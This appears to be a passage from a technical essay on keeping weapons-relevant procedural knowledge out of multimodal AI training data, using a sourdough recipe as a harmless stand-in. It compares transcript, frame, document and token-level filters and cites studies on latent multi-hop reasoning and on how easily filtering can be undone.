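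The slow stage helped most with deceptive information, raising accuracy from 52.0% to 76.4%. It didn't help with illegal activities, the category nearest to weapons, although 26 clips are too few to show a small effect. In one published example, the model's written reasoning gave the probe's estimate as one reason for changing the answer, so that reasoning isn't always an independent check on the fast stage.

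The design also limits the information SafeLens could get from a tutorial. With 20 frames from a ten-minute video, the two seconds of adding salt would have only about a 7% chance of appearing. Nahin and colleagues describe no transcript among the inputs, so SafeLens would also miss a spoken quantity, and a written one might be illegible after the frames are shrunk. OmniGuard, another moderation model in the comparison, can process sound as well as text, images and video, so its design is better suited to tutorials, even though it scored lower on these short clips.

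### Judging the words instead

A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving a text model the video's transcript. Ten minutes of narration is around 1,500 words, while ten minutes of video at four frames per second is 2,400 frames. The transcript of a narrated tutorial usually includes the quantities and mostly follows the order of the work. The developer could also run an existing text filter on it.

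Text models, however, often make mistakes with procedures. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 6,885 sets of instructions from wikiHow. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of shuffled steps in 63.0% of cases, and in 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. It identified a step swapped in from another procedure 66.5% of the time. The ordering scores probably understate the model's ability, since some procedures work in more than one order. They also matter less for a filter, because a transcript is normally already in order and the filter only has to recognise what the transcript teaches.

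The serious weakness of transcript filters is that they can miss silent demonstrations. If a baker shapes a loaf to background music, the transcript contains nothing to score. Suppose 30% of hazardous videos had no useful speech and a transcript filter caught 90% of the rest. Its overall recall would be 63%, and a better text model could raise that to at most 70%. Even a demonstrator who talks may say "now add this" and show the ingredient without naming it. The novices in the Active Site trial may have valued YouTube for this kind of visual demonstration.

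For silent videos, a vision model could write a description or a list of steps for the text model to judge. Song and colleagues' audit provides some evidence that this can work. A small model captioned 32 frames of each video separately, without seeing the question, and Claude Opus 5 received only the captions. On 23 of 78 benchmarks, its score came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video, and on 9 it was higher, but on most of the 78 it fell more than five points short. The comparison also involves two different models, so a stronger text model may have made up for some information missing from the captions.

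A written description can omit an important detail or add one that the video didn't show. In the REVEAL stress tests, researchers removed a segment from each video and asked for a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro left the missing action out of its summary in only 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people. A text filter that received such a summary couldn't distinguish the steps in the video from invented ones. It also couldn't determine whether a substance was salt or sugar if the video model described it only as "white powder".

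Transcript filters and frame filters therefore fail on different videos. A developer can at least measure how much speech each video contains to estimate how much of the corpus has too little for a transcript filter to work.

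## What should be judged together, and what should be removed?

A filter that processes more material at once can detect more kinds of hazard, but it needs more compute and has more harmless material to misread. A developer could choose any of these units of judgment:

| Unit | What becomes detectable | Extra material and error |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A whole procedure in one chart or screenshot | Very little material, but no context |
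| Image with caption | What a quantity refers to | Captions that are wrong or belong to another picture |
| Page | The order of a short procedure, and combinations of items | Adverts, menus and unrelated pictures |
| Document | Steps and quantities on different pages | Long harmless passages that can hide a short hazardous one |
| Video | Movement, and speech that goes with it | Far more data, and brief events that fall between sampled frames |
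| Linked series | A procedure split into several parts | Unrelated items grouped by mistake |
| Whole corpus | Facts that combine across sources | Too many combinations to check |

On many websites, a page is the whole document, but a scanned manual might list its ingredients on page 3 and its timings on page 40. A filter that judged each page separately could pass both pages.

Captions help only if they match their pictures, and many web captions don't. *Multimodal datasets* cites an earlier filter that judged each picture and its caption together, using a vision model to predict text labels for the picture. The filter removed 60% of the incoming pairs, most of which were probably just badly matched.

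To judge a linked series, such as a five-part video course, the developer first has to find the parts. *OBELICS* grouped documents by web address and by site to remove duplicates. Similar grouping could bring a tutorial's parts together, but on a large site it would also group thousands of unrelated pages.

No filter can process a whole corpus at once, but a developer can count how often each image appears in it. The same team deleted every image that appeared more than ten times. They kept images with only a few copies because the text around each copy tended to be different. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't delete every copy of a photograph just because one of the documents containing it is hazardous.

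### Matching the filter to the training example

A filter should judge together at least everything the model will receive in one training example. Otherwise, the model can learn from a connection that the filter could not detect.

If a developer splits the six-picture bread manual into image-caption pairs and shuffles them among billions of others, the order survives only in caption clues such as "step 4". A filter that scores each pair then sees everything the model gets from one example. But if the developer keeps the manual as an interleaved document, the model receives all six pictures in order with their captions, while a per-image filter receives only one picture at a time.

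The same web pages can end up in two dataset formats. *Chitrakshara* presents one dataset that keeps pictures within the text of the page and another that pairs pictures with their alt text, the short description a web author attaches to an image. A recipe's quantities might be in the first dataset but missing from the second, so a single hazard score for the page wouldn't suit both.

There is some evidence that models learn from the order of pictures within an example. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a dataset made from 75,000 instructional videos, mostly on school subjects such as mathematics and physics. The developers turned the videos into documents that interleave key frames with a cleaned-up transcript and any on-screen text. When they shuffled the pictures within documents and trained a model on the result, its average accuracy on seven tests fell significantly, and it fell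 further as they shuffled more of the documents. Shuffling made little difference with MMC4, a dataset of ordinary web pages, and caused a moderate decline with *OBELICS*.

The order of pictures seems to matter most in instructional material, which is also where procedural hazard would appear. A per-image filter might lose little on a typical web page but a lot on a tutorial. But the experiment measured school knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model could repeat a procedure.

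Other formats give the model much less information. One experiment in *Scalable and Accurate Self-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning* (2023) used eight-second clips as its training videos and replaced each clip's original narration with a caption from an image-captioning model. An eight-second clip can't show someone folding dough four times over two hours, and a generated caption probably wouldn't give the baking temperature. A filter for that dataset could judge each clip separately and still satisfy the rule.

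#### A minimum, not a target

One training example is often only part of a document. The videos in *2.5 Years in Class* average 18 minutes. The developers made 610,000 training examples from them, or about eight per video, so each covers a little over two minutes. A recipe's ingredients could be in the first example and its oven temperature in the eighth.

A filter that judged each example separately would satisfy the rule but might pass all eight. Judging the whole video before splitting it would be safer, partly because the model might connect the pieces anyway. That judgment would also still apply if the developer later reused the corpus with longer training examples.

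### Can a model connect facts from separate documents?

If models could easily combine anything in their training data, matching the filter to a single example would achieve little. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with a city labelled only "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the city's distance from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The city was Paris, but no single statement contained enough information to identify it.

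The researchers repeated this with four other cities. When asked directly for the city's name, with none of the statements in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the local food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the two were compared.

This result is worrying because deleting every sentence that states a fact may not stop a model from learning it, though the conditions were unusually favourable to the model. It saw about 5,000 statements for each city, all using the same label, in a dataset built for the purpose. It did poorly on a harder task, working out a hidden pair of mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

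*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists related findings, including that models can describe a behaviour that their training demonstrated but did not describe, and that they absorb more from sources that other training data show to be reliable. Models may be able to make the same kind of inference from pictures. *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) reports that models can combine visual information from separate training examples, though not always reliably.

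#### Two facts, one document

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) compared facts from the same document with facts from different ones. They taught models facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

- When the two facts came from separate documents and the model had to answer immediately, it did no better than chance, even though it knew both facts.
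- When the two facts came from the same document, an immediate answer was right more often than chance. Unrelated text between the facts could make this harder.
- When the model could reason step by step in writing, it usually answered correctly even if the facts came from separate documents.

The difference between the first two results supports judging at least a whole training document. The third result shows a limit to this approach, because current models routinely write out their reasoning before answering. A filter that breaks up a hazardous document but leaves all its facts elsewhere in the corpus may only add a step to the model's reasoning.

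Requiring a model to answer immediately also does less to stop it from combining facts than the first result suggests. Balesni and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 20% when one of the two facts was real and the model had learned it in its original training. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested newer models on real facts, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-fact questions correctly, and every model was at or near chance on four-fact questions.

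A procedure usually links more than four facts, so a model would probably have to reason in writing to assemble one from scattered sources. It would also have to work out which facts belong together, whereas the questions in these tests already specify what to connect. A document-level filter is therefore still valuable because it removes sources in which the facts are already connected. If a model can connect the facts itself, the developer would have to remove a fact essential to the procedure everywhere it appears.

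### Judging widely and deleting narrowly

A filter can delete only part of what it reads. Dataset builders already vary how much they remove within one pipeline. *MINT-1T* removes a whole document if it contains a single explicit picture, but only replaces email addresses with dummy ones. *Chitrakshara* deletes a single picture if its file name contains "placeholder" and the whole document if the name contains a sexual term.

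The most detailed study of narrow removal for safety covers text only. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without losing biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which small models barely learn in the first place. The method had four steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out about 600 medical ones.
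2. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
3. They trained a much smaller classifier on the labelled text. It combines one model that reads forwards with another that reads backwards, so its score for a token can depend on the words on both sides.
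4. They ran the classifier over a corpus of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the result.

They tried two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking lets the model read the token but gives it no training signal for predicting that token. Removal also replaces the token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

#### How it compares with removing whole documents

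Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering slowed a model's learning of medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both slowdowns grew with model size. At 521 million parameters, the researchers also varied how much they filtered, and token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in performance on medicine.

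The practical difference between token and document filtering is smaller than a 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance. Token filtering had a clearer advantage on open-ended medical questions, where it reduced accuracy much more than document filtering did.

Token removal also made the model easier to control. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The one trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

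A newer comparison, by Glarou and Jaggi (2026) in *DETER*, is less favourable to token filtering. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, again with medicine as the target. At the largest size, both filters removed about 20% of tokens. Token filtering raised the model's loss on medical questions (its error in predicting the right answer) 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also raised the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. At that setting, it was stronger but hardly more precise. Glarou and Jaggi didn't try to find the best setting for each filter, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.

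They also measured how much further training on medical papers a filtered model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Undoing document filtering took 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one novel, and undoing token filtering took 0.23 million, about two novels. Rathi and Radford's figures for a somewhat larger model imply a roughly ninefold difference between the two methods rather than a twofold one. Either way, someone with both the model and the missing material can restore the knowledge quickly by this measure. O'Brien and colleagues' much larger models resisted further training for far longer, as measured by multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

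Glarou and Jaggi found that a developer can make filtering harder to undo by also training the model *against* some of the removed documents. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens. It also makes a filter's mistakes more serious, because the model may unlearn harmless material that the filter removed in error.

#### Why the label needs more context than the deletion

The word "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and only the surrounding text shows which. Once a filter has used that text to determine the meaning, it can delete just the one word. Similarly, a filter may have to read a whole recipe to determine that "10 grams" refers to salt, and could then hide just those two words.

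Rathi and Radford's classifier processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while the models they trained processed 2,048. Their filter therefore didn't match the length of the training example, as the rule requires, but it still worked well. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, and a few nearby sentences usually settle whether a word is medical. A filter for procedures probably needs more context, because a quantity on page 40 of a manual may depend on an ingredient list on page 3.

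The labels can be coarse. When the researchers gave every token the label of its whole document, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. Labeling whole documents would save a developer a lot of work, but the result may not hold for photographs. A classifier can learn which words are medical because they are much more common in medical documents, whereas a photograph of a flask could appear on both hazardous and harmless pages.

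### Partial removal for pictures and video

Researchers have tried several kinds of partial removal on text or video, mostly for reasons other than safety.

| What the developer removes | What stays | Closest published trial |
|---|---|---|
| Key frames or clips | Narration, including any quantities | *2.5 Years in Class*, to improve quality |
| On-screen text | Pictures and narration | The same dataset, to measure its value |
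| Quantities or names in text | Pictures and their order | Medical terms in text; email addresses in *MINT-1T* |
| Narration | The silent demonstration | *Scalable and Accurate Self-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning*, to improve training |
| The training signal for a passage | The passage itself, as something the model reads | Medical text and private data |

No published experiment appears to have used any of these to remove weapons-relevant procedures from images or video.

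*2.5 Years in Class* dropped clips that showed little of educational value, such as a shot of the speaker's face, but kept their narration because it might still be useful. A developer who removed hazardous clips this way would leave every spoken quantity in the corpus. Leaving out on-screen text lowered the trained model's average accuracy from 31.1% to 28.8%, so the model learned something from that text, but most of what it learned came from elsewhere.

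Hiding speech from a model's input doesn't necessarily stop the model from learning it. *Masking Modalities for Cross-modal Video Retrieval* (2021) usually hid the transcript from the input but kept it as the training target, which the model learned to match from the pictures and sound. To remove narration for safety, a developer would have to take it out of the input, including the soundtrack, and out of the training target.

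Loss masking has the opposite weakness, since the model still takes the masked passage as input. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced some words in the training text with wrong ones. Masking the loss on predictable replacements repaired none of the damage, because the model still used the wrong words to predict later ones. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that removal works better than masking.

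*Surprise Masking* (2026), a paper on keeping private data out of models, reports no clear benefit from also preventing the model from reading the masked tokens, but it tested this stricter method in only one training run. Discarding every record that contained a selected token left 293 records to train on, which shows that removing whole items can waste a lot of data when sensitive details are widespread.

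Loss masking makes even less sense for pictures. Many models that process pictures learn only to predict text, so a picture has no training signal of its own to remove. The developer would have to blank out the picture or mask the text that explains it.

A quantity can also appear several times, for example in a caption, in the narration and on a kitchen scale. *Surprise Masking* handles exact repeats by masking every copy of a selected passage in the same group of records. This would catch a repeated caption, but not the number on the scale or "ten grams" written as "10 g".

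### Three filters and one bread manual

Suppose a developer wants to keep the sourdough recipe out of a model but doesn't mind if the model can recognize flour and ovens. Here is how three designs would handle the manual.

| Design | What it loses | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image judgment and removal | At a normal threshold, nothing; at a low one, photographs of dough and ovens from many pages | Every caption, with all the quantities |
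| Whole-document judgment and removal | The whole manual, including anything harmless in it | Other copies and similar recipes that the filter missed |
| Whole-document judgment, partial removal | The quantities, and perhaps the names of some ingredients | The photographs, their order and gaps that other recipes may fill |

Removing images individually is the least effective approach. Even if it deleted all six photographs, the captions would still be a usable recipe, and most people in Wu and colleagues' experiment could put shuffled recipes in order from the text alone.

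Removing the whole document is the most reliable way to remove this particular source, but it can also remove harmless material. How much depends on how common the target is and how long the documents are. In *mOSCAR*, removing every document that contained an explicit picture removed only 0.5% of the images. But if the recipe took up one page of a 300-page cookbook, the developer would also lose 299 harmless pages. Splitting the book into chapters before removal would reduce that loss, as long as the filter had already judged the whole book.

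Partial removal makes false alarms much less damaging. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless documents, removing them entirely loses 10% of the harmless material, while hiding a twentieth of each loses only 0.5%. The damage could be greater than that figure suggests, because the hidden parts would often be the measurements in chemistry and biology pages, which a model needs to learn those subjects.

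The filter also has to find the right parts. The bread manual contains twelve amounts, times and temperatures. If the filter found each one 90% of the time, independently, it would find all twelve in only 28% of such manuals. It would usually miss one or two, which might not matter much, since one or two details, such as an oven temperature, aren't enough to bake a loaf.

A model trained on a thousand other bread recipes could easily fill in the missing quantities, so partial removal works best when the removed quantity is rare in the rest of the corpus.

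A developer could combine the second and third designs by removing entire documents that mainly teach a harmful procedure, and removing only the hazardous passage from long documents that have just one. Storing the scores separately from the decision to delete would help. *MONET* includes one detector's score for every image it publishes, so anyone using the dataset can apply a stricter threshold without running the detector again.

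### Choosing which documents to read closely

Judging every document as a whole takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer staged screening, in which a small classifier scores every picture and a larger model reads only the documents with at least one high-scoring picture.

The recall of the whole system is then:

overall recall = share of hazardous documents selected × recall of the larger model on those documents

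Suppose the image scores select 5% of all documents but only 40% of the hazardous ones, because the other hazardous documents show nothing unusual in any single picture. If the larger model catches 92% of the hazardous documents it reads, overall recall is about 37%. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise it above 40%. If the developer lowered the first threshold until it selected 80% of the hazardous documents, recall would reach about 74%, but the larger model might have to read a third of the corpus.

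This design misses documents like the bread manual. None of the manual's six photographs would score high, so it would never reach the model that could recognise the recipe.

A filter may work better if it screens words before pictures. *2.5 Years in Class* started with about 160,000 videos whose titles, descriptions and comments had passed a check, then used a language model to screen the transcripts before examining clips and single frames. It selected for educational quality and discarded nearly silent videos at the start. A hazard filter that also discarded them would remove silent demonstrations that a transcript can't reveal, but it would lose every harmless video that is nearly silent too.

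A developer who wants to keep silent videos could select a document if either its pictures or its words score high. If image scores found 40% of hazardous documents and text scores found 70%, the two together would find 82%, provided their misses were independent. The misses would probably overlap, since both scores could easily miss a manual with ordinary photographs and terse captions.

Checking layout might catch some of those. A run of similar pictures with short captions between them is often a tutorial, whatever its subject. Most of the documents this rule selected would be harmless tutorials on subjects like baking, knitting or assembling furniture, but at this stage a false alarm only uses the compute needed to read the document.
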